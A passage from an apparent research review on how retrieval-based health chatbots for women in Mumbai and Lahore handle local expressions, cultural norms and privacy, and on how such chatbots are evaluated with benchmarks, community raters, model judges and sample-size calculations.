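For *Between Myths and Metaphors*, Humayun, Zubair and Mustafa (2026) observed 40 consultations at a charitable hospital in Lahore and interviewed patients, doctors and nurses. Women spoke of "meeting the husband" for sex and said "the date has not come" for a late period. Patients used some such expressions out of embarrassment and others because they did not know the medical word. Other phrases were hospital shorthand. In a maternity ward, a "small operation" is an episiotomy, a cut that widens the vaginal opening during birth, and "Is the child normal?" often means "Will I need a caesarean?"

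A retriever would probably handle that last question badly. The question is worded as one about a child's health, so its vector is likely to be closer to passages on foetal abnormalities than to passages on caesareans. Keyword matching would not help either, because the question doesn't contain "caesarean" or a similar term. The generator could then give an accurate, correctly cited answer to a question the woman had not asked.

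Translating a question before retrieval can make the results worse. A user of the Myna Bolo chatbot wrote "baccha kyu nahi rukta", meaning that she could not get pregnant, but the system interpreted it as a question about why a baby won't stop crying. Even a perfect article on infertility then had little chance of reaching the prompt. The chatbot interpreted almost the same phrase correctly in another conversation, so a single test could easily have missed the problem. It also confused *rokna* and *rukna*, two similar verbs that Myna's staff needed it to distinguish in questions about abortion and miscarriage.

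A knowledge base made from official documents in the local language could still use words that neither patients nor doctors know. The Urdu instructions for a common vaginal cream call the vagina the "hidden body part", and medical textbooks use a different formal term. None of the 15 gynaecologists consulted recognised either expression. In practice, they say "menstrual pathway".

Humayun and colleagues tested how well five models without retrieval interpreted 71 prompts based on patients' expressions. A gynaecologist accepted 89% of the interpretations from GPT-4o, 82% from Claude Sonnet 4 and 68% from GPT-OSS, an open-weight model. Two smaller open-weight models did so badly in a first round that she did not review their interpretations. No model correctly interpreted "Is the child normal?" or *athra*, a supposed curse that causes repeated miscarriages.

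The researchers explain that the scores are too generous because a model got full credit for giving one plausible meaning of a phrase, even if the phrase had several. Patients use *rasoli*, roughly "growth", for fibroids, cysts, polyps and ectopic pregnancies, which develop outside the womb. The models usually mentioned only fibroids. Suppose that of 100 women who mention a *rasoli*, 80 have a fibroid, 15 a cyst and 5 an ectopic pregnancy. A model that always discusses fibroids would score 100% on this test but be right for only 80 of the women, and it would miss all five ectopic pregnancies, which can be fatal. Newer models may recognise more of these expressions, but the word alone is not enough to identify a woman's condition.

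Adding more phrasings to the knowledge base, as the Lahore team did, helps with expressions that have one meaning, but keeping up with all the phrasings is hard. IDR, an Indian online publication about development, describes this problem with Disha Didi, the Ipas Development Foundation's WhatsApp chatbot for adolescent girls. Staff had a bank of nearly 20,000 real questions, but girls used so many different words for menstruation that the chatbot often gave wrong answers. Ipas first had counsellors reply to unresolved questions by chat, but the girls were often offline by then. It now runs a live helpline from 7 am to 7 pm daily.

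When an expression is ambiguous, the chatbot has to ask what the user means. Humayun and colleagues recommend designing on the assumption that misunderstanding is normal. Open questions may not work. When Myna Bolo asked one woman about her periods, weight and health problems, the woman replied that she didn't know anything and wanted to hear the possible reasons. A yes-or-no question, such as "Do you want to know whether you will need an operation?", would be easier to answer.

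### What the documents contributed

Neither chatbot study ran its system without the documents, and nor did the Queerbot study, so nobody knows how much retrieval improved the answers. The two chatbots' designs do show which parts of the service could have come from retrieval.

| Feature | Mumbai | Lahore |
|---|---|---|
| Medical facts | Myna's documents and GPT-4's own knowledge | Gynaecologist's answers and GPT-4o's own knowledge |
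| Local wording | Translation before retrieval, dictionary afterwards | Rephrased questions in the knowledge base, language classifier |
| Tone | Prompt, with corrections from Myna's doctors | Prompt |
| Privacy | No specific protection reported | WhatsApp's delete and archive functions |
| Human help | Remote consultations with doctors | Researchers and a doctor who monitored the logs |

The closest thing to a baseline is the Lahore workshops, where students tried ordinary ChatGPT. When asked whether "filthy" blood stays in the body, it once answered that the blood is usually clean and another time advised seeing a doctor if filthy blood remained inside. The finished chatbot's knowledge base contains a gynaecologist's answer to a very similar question, which should prevent this contradiction. But the finished chatbot also had a different prompt, which alone might have prevented it.

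Retrieval should also be good at supplying local services and laws, but Myna Bolo had trouble with both. It failed to name a free service, and when asked about the right age for sex, it said that the age of consent varies between countries without mentioning that it is 18 in India. Myna then added more legal information to its documents.

Much of what users liked had little to do with retrieval. The prompts set the friendly tone, and a doctor at Myna had the chatbot use the respectful form of "you". In later answers quoted in *Beyond the Rubric* (2025), which tested Myna Bolo on a medical benchmark, the chatbot calls the user "Didi", or elder sister. In Lahore, one student hesitated to ask personal questions until the chatbot used *karungi*, the feminine form of "I will do", although its developers had not given it a gender. It could as easily have used the masculine form, since Humayun and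 colleagues found that models playing a female doctor sometimes did.

Privacy depended largely on the users. Six of the 13 women in the Lahore trial shared a phone with a mother or sister. One archived the conversation, one deleted messages as soon as she read them, and one deleted the chat after the study. The other three kept the chat because no one else used the phone except a female relative. They might have chosen differently if they had asked about contraception.

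### Which culture should the answer fit?

Deva and colleagues propose a framework for deciding what a health chatbot should take into account. It divides a user's context into four layers.

| Layer | Examples | Advice to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Law, medical consensus | Put these in the knowledge base |
| Regional | Language, script, access to clinics | Choose a model that handles the language, and suggest services people can reach |
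| Community | Religion, caste, gender roles, diet | Add local knowledge, offer alternatives, and support women's control over their health |
| Individual | Household, privacy, age, income, marital status | Ask when it matters, and include advice on dealing with relatives |

This framework is a useful checklist, and it shows why a better knowledge base isn't enough. A retriever can look up facts such as the age of consent, but not a user's private circumstances, such as whether her mother reads her messages. The framework is based on a study of one chatbot, and nobody has yet tested whether following it improves the answers.

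Deva and colleagues also suggest how a chatbot should respond when a local practice conflicts with medicine. It should leave harmless practices alone. When a practice is harmful, it should present the evidence without insulting the practice. In either case, it should encourage the user to talk to a community leader and a doctor.

That works well for home remedies and food rules, but less well for norms about who may have sex, because the community leader may be one of the people enforcing them. An unmarried woman who followed this advice could put herself at risk from the people she most needs to avoid.

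### An unmarried woman asks about contraception

Suppose an unmarried 20-year-old student in Mumbai, who shares a phone with her mother, asks how to avoid getting pregnant. Neither chatbot study covers her case. The women listed in the Myna study were all married, and the Lahore team studied unmarried women but limited its chatbot to menstrual health.

One policy is for the chatbot to follow the local norm by explaining that contraception is for married couples, and perhaps suggesting that an unmarried user wait or talk to her mother. The practical argument is that a service that offends families may not last long enough to help anyone. *Socheton* (Sultana, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) studied 41 people in three conservative villages in Bangladesh. During two group discussions, women from outside the study dragged relatives away, and one denounced the researcher's "shameless American monkey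 business". Villagers also described charities that had arranged health sessions in schools, then cancelled them and apologised after rumours spread.

Breaking the norm can also harm the user. When a health worker recommended menstrual cups to the villagers, one woman objected that inserting anything into an unmarried girl's vagina would be a sin, and that her family would be unable to marry her off if people found out. She accepted that the cups might be useful but wanted men to learn about them first.

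Still, the student in Mumbai almost certainly knows the norm already. Repeating it would leave her as likely to get pregnant as before, and she might turn to someone who knows less. In Bangladesh, a girl of 13 or 14 asked a neighbour about spots around her vagina. The neighbour blamed evil spirits and recommended a remedy, and the girl got an infection. She then skipped school and travelled miles to find a doctor who wouldn't know her. The Lahore students valued having a source that contradicted their relatives. One was glad that the chatbot "denied those myths" her family believed.

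The chatbot could instead ignore the norm and give her the same answer it would give anyone, listing methods and their failure rates and suggesting a clinic visit. This treats her as an adult and avoids guessing her beliefs from where she lives. It also suits people who want facts without a lecture. A student in Lahore who would have hesitated to question a doctor in front of her mother said of the chatbot, "You can ask any questions without hesitation."

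But advice that ignores a woman's circumstances may be impossible to follow. Twelve of the women in the Bangladesh study needed permission from a husband or male head of the family to see a doctor. In the Lahore workshops, a student recalled Snapchat's chatbot recommending a walk at night, in a city where women consider it dangerous to go out after dark. If a chatbot tells the student in Mumbai to visit a clinic, she may have to sit in a waiting room with her aunt's neighbours.

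A neutral answer can also seem culturally sensitive while avoiding the difficult part of the question. In *OpenBloom*, Hua, Daruka and colleagues (2026) built a tool that turns an article on reproductive health into quiz questions, and asked 34 people, mostly young students, to try it with articles of their choice. The questions were generally inoffensive, but they mostly rephrased the article or tested recall, and did little to make people reflect on stigma. The participants came through a university mailing list, so their standards may differ from those of women in Mumbai. Even so, a chatbot could easily fall short in the same way by giving the student correct facts about the pill without explaining how to get it or where to keep it.

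The third policy is to give her the same full information, plus a plan that is safe in her situation. The chatbot would first ask whether anyone else reads messages on her phone and explain how to delete the conversation. It would describe the main methods, including emergency contraception, mention that condoms also protect against infections, and name a clinic or pharmacy that serves unmarried women. It could also help her compare the risk of discovery with each method. Her mother might find a packet of pills. A contraceptive injection leaves nothing to find, but it can change her periods, which her mother might notice. If she felt pressured to have sex, the chatbot could offer to connect her with a counsellor.

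This is close to the framework by Deva and colleagues, who advise developers to provide information on contraception while acknowledging the taboo. Retrieval would supply the medical facts and the list of clinics, while the questions about her phone and the counsellor would have to come from the prompt and from staff. An outdated list could expose her if, for example, a clinic had started asking for a parent's consent.

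The plan also depends on things she may not want to reveal, and her answers create a new risk if the system stores them. The chatbot could also wrongly assume that her family is a threat. One woman in the Lahore trial said of her mother, "I will only trust the information if she says it's correct." The chatbot should therefore ask whether she trusts anyone before advising her to keep a secret.

Shahnawaz and colleagues acknowledge that their private chatbot may reinforce the idea that women should not discuss these subjects openly. They reply that designers can't ethically tell women to live differently to suit a technology, and that private answers may gradually weaken the stigma. Their two-week study of 13 women was too short to test the second claim. The first seems right, since a woman would bear the consequences of openly challenging her family.

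The third policy is the best of the three for her because she can ignore a warning about her phone if she doesn't need it, but she can't use information the chatbot withholds.

One of Myna's testers asked whether a 15-year-old girl can do family planning. The chatbot replied that she could think about it, though education usually comes first at that age, then suggested condoms or pills and a consultation with a doctor. It did not mention the age of consent or ask whether anyone was pressuring her. Deva and colleagues call the missing legal information a critical gap. A legal warning alone could frighten a girl away from help, especially if an adult is abusing her. She also needs the health information and a counsellor who can explain what must stay confidential and what must be disclosed.

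### Who decides, and who else has to learn?

Community control would not necessarily protect either of them. Sultana and colleagues designed Socheton, a quiz app in which users could report false information or offensive language, and doctors and language moderators would review the reports with AI's help. They showed 28 people a prototype with no working AI, so the study records reactions to the idea, not to a chatbot's answers.

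Some participants feared that conservative users would take over the reporting system. One man expected people to report medical content in some areas and religious content in others, and asked how the AI would protect minorities. A doctor cited a recent campaign in which people burned a schoolbook chapter about a character raised as a boy who comes to live as a woman. If a majority of users could vote to remove information on contraception before marriage, the first policy would in effect apply again to the student in Mumbai.

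Another participant doubted that teaching women alone would change much. "But my bedroom is dictated by my husband," she said. Her father-in-law dictated the household, she added, and neither man would listen to her. Others in the study suggested involving the mosques, where many of the village men had first learned about these subjects. A doctor recalled that some earlier condom campaigns in Bangladesh had relied on sex workers to teach men.

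## How can one tell whether an answer fits a culture?

People from the culture have to read an answer to judge whether it fits, because cheaper methods miss much of what they notice. To tell whether retrieval improved the answer, they also need to compare it with one generated without retrieval. None of the community chatbots described so far was evaluated with this comparison, and the result for the chatbot tested on a standard medical test is hard to interpret.

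### A test that misfired

OpenAI's HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations. Doctors wrote a list of criteria for each conversation, each worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model checks which criteria an answer meets. *Beyond the Rubric* used 330 single-message questions on sexual and reproductive health to test Myna Bolo, the retrieval chatbot for women in Mumbai. Myna Bolo answered 244 and gave no answer to the other 86, mainly because the questions mentioned places outside its knowledge base or asked for specialist details such as diagnostic codes.

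The paper describes the scores as consistently low but gives no average. Two reviewers then read the answers and found that some had lost points for giving Indian rather than American information. When asked about the laws on breastfeeding in public, Myna Bolo replied that India has no law against it and suggested a shawl for privacy, but the criterion required a mention of legal protection in the United States. Asked about the cost of a contraceptive coil, the chatbot explained that government hospitals fit them free and that pharmacies sell them for 150 to 300 rupees. The criterion for that question required American insurance rules and prices of up to $3,500.

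Other criteria pointed to possible gaps in the answers. When asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, Myna Bolo recommended local ones such as rohu and pomfret, but the criterion required a list of high-mercury fish to avoid. The reviewers call that list American, but it includes shark, which people also eat in Mumbai, and the chatbot named no fish to avoid.

When a woman said her period was almost two weeks late, the chatbot listed possible causes, with stress first and pregnancy last, and then added, "If there's a chance, think about taking a test." The reviewers defend this as tactful where sex before marriage is taboo. But the chatbot could have suggested the test first without asking about her sex life, and a pregnant woman who stops reading at "stress" may lose time she needs.

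The most worrying answer went to a woman who had given birth two weeks earlier and was crying every day. Myna Bolo suggested turmeric milk, meditation and chamomile tea, and seeing a doctor if the feelings didn't go away. The criterion required the names of antidepressants. The reviewers reasonably object that she would need a prescription, but the answer also didn't say that effective treatment exists or which symptoms are urgent.

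Both reviewers were co-authors of the paper, which presents seven selected cases, so it is unclear how much of the low scoring came from foreign criteria. The questions were also part of the problem, since a woman in Ohio could have asked the one about breastfeeding in exactly the same words. A fair test of a local chatbot has to state where the user lives and use criteria that fit that place.

### Rewriting the test for one country

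In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check how much of HealthBench could be used in Japan without changes. The model classified 82% of the conversations as usable, but the grading criteria for only 39%. People everywhere ask about chest pain, but the right advice depends on the local ambulance number and the medicines sold there.

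In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), doctors adapted 79 of the conversations and their criteria. The team then tested 18 models on both a plain machine translation and the adapted version. The average score rose only from 0.424 to 0.451, and the models' ranking stayed roughly the same.

Individual verdicts changed much more. In 44 cases the conversation was identical in both versions, so the team could grade the same answers against both versions of the criteria. The verdict flipped on 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% when the grader reapplied an unchanged criterion. In one chest pain case from Brazil, the translated criterion required a Brazilian emergency number, and none of the 54 answers met it. Forty-eight met the Japanese criterion because they told the user to call 119.

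So a translated test may be good enough to rank models, but not to check whether a particular chatbot sends people to the right ambulance. More than a third of the problems the doctors corrected were faults in the original criteria that had nothing to do with culture, including one that took away 8 points for correct first aid. Myna Bolo may also have lost points to such faults.

### When the format changes the result

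Tests of values have a different weakness, which is that a model's answers can depend on the format of the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The format could therefore matter more than the difference between two typical countries.

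They also tested values indirectly, using 600 pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist. The models' preferences shifted when the models had to give reasons before choosing, and when the prompt cast them as a job applicant instead of a hiring manager.

In a third experiment, Khan and colleagues re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than lives in others. The model ranked the countries when the scale had no neutral option, but once one was added, it chose "no preference" every time for all 11 countries.

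Khan and colleagues also found that models could not imitate particular countries when asked to, but that result is probably out of date, since newer models place countries fairly well on the values map once the prompt names them. Models have remained sensitive to wording, and a friendly or combative tone affects the results on that map. Scoring can distort results too. ValuesRAG, for example, treats 5 and 6 on a ten-point scale as opposites. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their test design before they see any results, so that they cannot pick the format that gives the answer they want.

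Multiple-choice questions can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, asked eight models about the culture of the Igbo people of Nigeria, for instance how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. On the same 59 questions, GPT-4o mini picked the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 97.2% and 26.0%. Only one native speaker graded the explanations. A second might have been more generous, but is unlikely to have closed gaps of more than 70 points. A rise in multiple-choice scores after retrieval is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will explain a custom better.

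### What local readers notice

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle pointed out that a wink and a twitch look the same. A "thin" description records that an eye closed, and a "thick" one explains what the wink meant. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests of cultural quality are thin. They asked 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka to judge AI-generated images of their own cultures, first alone and then in workshops of about four hours. The participants looked for five kinds of fault.

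| Kind of fault | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower has the wrong shape |
| Missing | Pictures of Sri Lanka never show a beach or a railway station |
| Not specific | Clothes look Arab instead of Pakistani |
| Incoherent | Women at a press club wear jewellery, although women go there to protest |
| Wrong connotation | Every Pakistani man has a beard |

Only the Lotus Tower is easy to check against a photograph. Judging the others takes experience, and participants sometimes could explain their objection only by saying that the image had a "vibe".

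Written answers have the same kinds of fault. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 19 people from five African communities evaluated 199 illustrated stories about living with diabetes. Models had put *sadza*, a Zimbabwean food, into stories about three communities outside Zimbabwe, and had described a traditional Xhosa dance as something to eat. The stories for Mozambique were in fluent Portuguese, but one participant thought the grammar sounded Brazilian. Some stories failed even though they contained no mistakes, including one that a Xhosa participant said "anybody from any culture could narrate".

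Retrieved documents can easily correct a detail such as a dance while leaving the rest of the answer unchanged. *TALES* (2025) found that models can give facts about India when asked directly but don't reliably use them when writing a story, so supplying more facts may not be enough.

Evaluators can also measure how a model's text affects people. Agarwal and colleagues had 115 Indians write short pieces, such as an essay on a favourite festival, with suggestions from an Indian or a global model. Suggestions from both kinds of model made the writing more Western or more exotic.

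Thick evaluation is slow. Ochieng and colleagues held about 30 hours of group discussions after each participant had spent a week practising. The method also produces disagreements that more discussion won't settle. One Pakistani participant wanted pictures to show women in traditional dress because most women wear it. Another wanted at least one picture in four to show a woman in modern clothes. A participant from Kashmir explained that adding women in hijabs may count as diversity elsewhere, but Muslims are the majority in Kashmir. She wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and non-Muslim women too.

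### Can a model do the judging?

Many researchers use a language model to judge answers because it can grade thousands overnight. This works rather well if someone has already written down what a good answer contains. In the Japanese study, the best model judge matched the doctors' final verdicts more closely (0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement) than two doctors matched each other before discussion (0.76). In *The Culture Within* (2026), two model judges checked whether answers followed a documented social norm and agreed with people 86% to 87% of the time.

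Without such a guide, judges do much worse. Uzor and colleagues measured agreement between Gemini 2.0 Flash and their human grader using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.83 for language quality but only about 0.11 for cultural accuracy, where Gemini's scores were too high. This is not surprising, since Gemini itself could fully explain only a quarter of the customs.

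*JuICE* (2026) is the most detailed test of this problem. In it, 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh checked 1,050 long answers and marked 7,470 cultural or linguistic errors. In one Indonesian story, the scent of jasmine makes a city street pleasant, but Indonesian readers associate it with funerals. The best AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the errors, and 46% of the passages it flagged were real errors. The six best judges found only 19% to 31% of the cases where essential context was missing.

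Checking answers against reference material does not solve this. JuICE broke answers into claims and verified each one, but the results matched native speakers' judgements poorly, and the match was worse with Google Search as the source than with Wikipedia. A system that retrieves from Wikipedia and also checks its answers against Wikipedia would have the same gaps in both steps.

Judges can still help people find errors. The native speakers marked about two errors per answer on their own, then confirmed others that models proposed, which brought the final set to about seven per answer.

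A model judge that works for one community may fail for another. In the African study, the scores of five model judges correlated strongly with those of Luo participants (0.82 to 0.89), but only weakly with those of Xhosa participants (0.26 to 0.40), too weakly to rely on. Participants from the Xichangana community in Mozambique gave their stories an average of 24.5 out of 100, while the judges scored the same stories 35 to 45 points higher. The Xichangana participants also agreed with each other least, but all of them thought the stories were poor.

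Having a judge compare two answers instead of scoring one may help. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports an evaluation in Indian languages where agreement with people was 0.49 for comparisons and 0.31 for direct scores. For Bengali, agreement was very low with both methods.

A judge may agree with human raters who don't represent the culture in question. *Jury Duty* (2026) makes this point about images that Americans and mainland Chinese people rate differently. The same problem can arise within a country. If upper-caste Hindus supply all the ratings used to check a judge, a high score shows only that the judge shares their view.

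### A test that isolates retrieval

A team that has built a knowledge base for questions like that of the left-handed woman in Jaipur should test whether it helps by giving one model the same questions and instructions four times, changing only the documents.

| Documents in the prompt | What this version is for |
|---|---|
| None | Shows what the model can do already |
| Passages of equal length on an unrelated subject | Shows whether extra text alone changes the answers |
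| Passages chosen by the retriever | Shows what users would get |
| The best passage, chosen by a person | Shows how much the retriever is missing |

Irrelevant documents are an important control because any text in the prompt can make a model give firmer or longer answers. If passages about train timetables raised the scores as much as passages about left-handed diners did, the improvement could not be credited to the content of the knowledge base. The instructions must make sense in all four versions, so they should tell the model to use any documents that help, and not to answer only from them.

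Raters should not know which version they are reading. *Culture Within* hid this from its raters. Researchers testing retrieval would also have to remove citations, which would reveal the version, and test separately whether users find them useful. Each rater should score alone before any discussion, as the South Asian and African participants did.

For the dinner in Jaipur, the raters should include people from the city, and enough left-handed people to report their scores separately. The overall average can hide a loss. If 90% of raters belong to the majority and their scores rise by 6 points, while those of the other 10% fall by 4, the average still rises by 5:

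$$
0.9\times 6+0.1\times(-4)=5.0
$$

Facts, norms and respect also need separate scores. An answer might correctly state that many families in Jaipur expect guests to eat with the right hand, but wrongly imply that all of them do, and then advise the woman to hide a "bad habit". It would get full marks for facts, perhaps half for norms and none for respect. A single score would hide these differences, and retrieval could raise the score for facts while lowering the score for respect.

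The team should report the number of harmful answers separately from any average, because a hundred slightly better replies do not make up for one that exposes a woman to violence. Finding none does not show that the true rate is zero. If the true rate of harmful answers is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent answers is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Monitors saw no harm in the Lahore trial, but the chatbot wrote perhaps 200 of the 403 messages, so the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

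### How many questions it takes

Small improvements need surprisingly large tests. Suppose retrieval raises the share of correct answers from 60% to 65%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. If each version gets its own set of questions, the number needed per version is roughly

$$
n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}
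$$

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Here that gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,470 questions per version. With 250 per version, the team could reliably detect only a rise of about 12 points.

Using the same questions in both versions is cheaper, because only those whose result changes provide information. Let *b* be the share that retrieval corrects and *c* the share that it spoils. Then

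$$
n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[b+c-(b-c)^2]}{(b-c)^2}
$$

If retrieval corrects 10% of answers and spoils 5%, the team needs about 460 questions to detect the 5-point gain. If it corrects 20% and spoils 15%, the team needs about 1,090 questions to detect the same gain. Uzor and colleagues used McNemar's test, which suits this kind of paired comparison, to check whether their models did worse in Igbo than in English.

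These figures assume independent questions, so ten rewordings of a question about left-handed guests count as little more than one. Adding raters doesn't make up for having few questions either. The ten-country story ratings had 90 raters but only ten story requests. To detect the same 5-point gain for a minority, a team needs about as many additional questions, rated by members of that minority. Few charities could pay for that, but they could reasonably look for larger effects or test only the subjects where a wrong answer would do the most damage.

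### What a small workshop can show

A workshop with eleven people cannot measure a gain of 5 points, but it is a good way to discover what to measure. If a problem would bother 20% of users, the chance that at least one of eleven participants notices it is

$$
1-0.8^{11}=0.91
$$

For a fault that affects 1% of users, the chance that a workshop finds it is only about 10%. A workshop will therefore find most common faults but miss most rare ones, unless the organisers deliberately invite the people those rare faults would hurt. These calculations assume that the participants are a random sample, but people recruited through a university mailing list or a charity's contacts are not.

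Participants can also explain why an answer is wrong, which a score cannot show, and a single example is enough to prove that a serious fault exists. A developer would immediately know what to fix from the Mozambican participants' complaint about Brazilian grammar, but not from an average score of 24.5.

The next step is to turn such complaints into criteria. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) explores this for pictures, and community members help define what counts as a good one. Other raters, or a model judge they have checked, can then apply the criteria to hundreds of answers. The JuICE team tried something similar by giving definitions and examples of each kind of error to the open-weight model Gemma 4. The share of subtle errors it found rose by about 7 percentage points, but it also raised more false alarms, so its overall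 score barely improved.

Someone also has to update the criteria as customs change. One Indian participant in the image workshops remembered a mother and grandmother who covered their heads, but no longer saw women doing so, even in villages. A rubric based on the older custom would now mark an accurate picture of women with uncovered heads as wrong.
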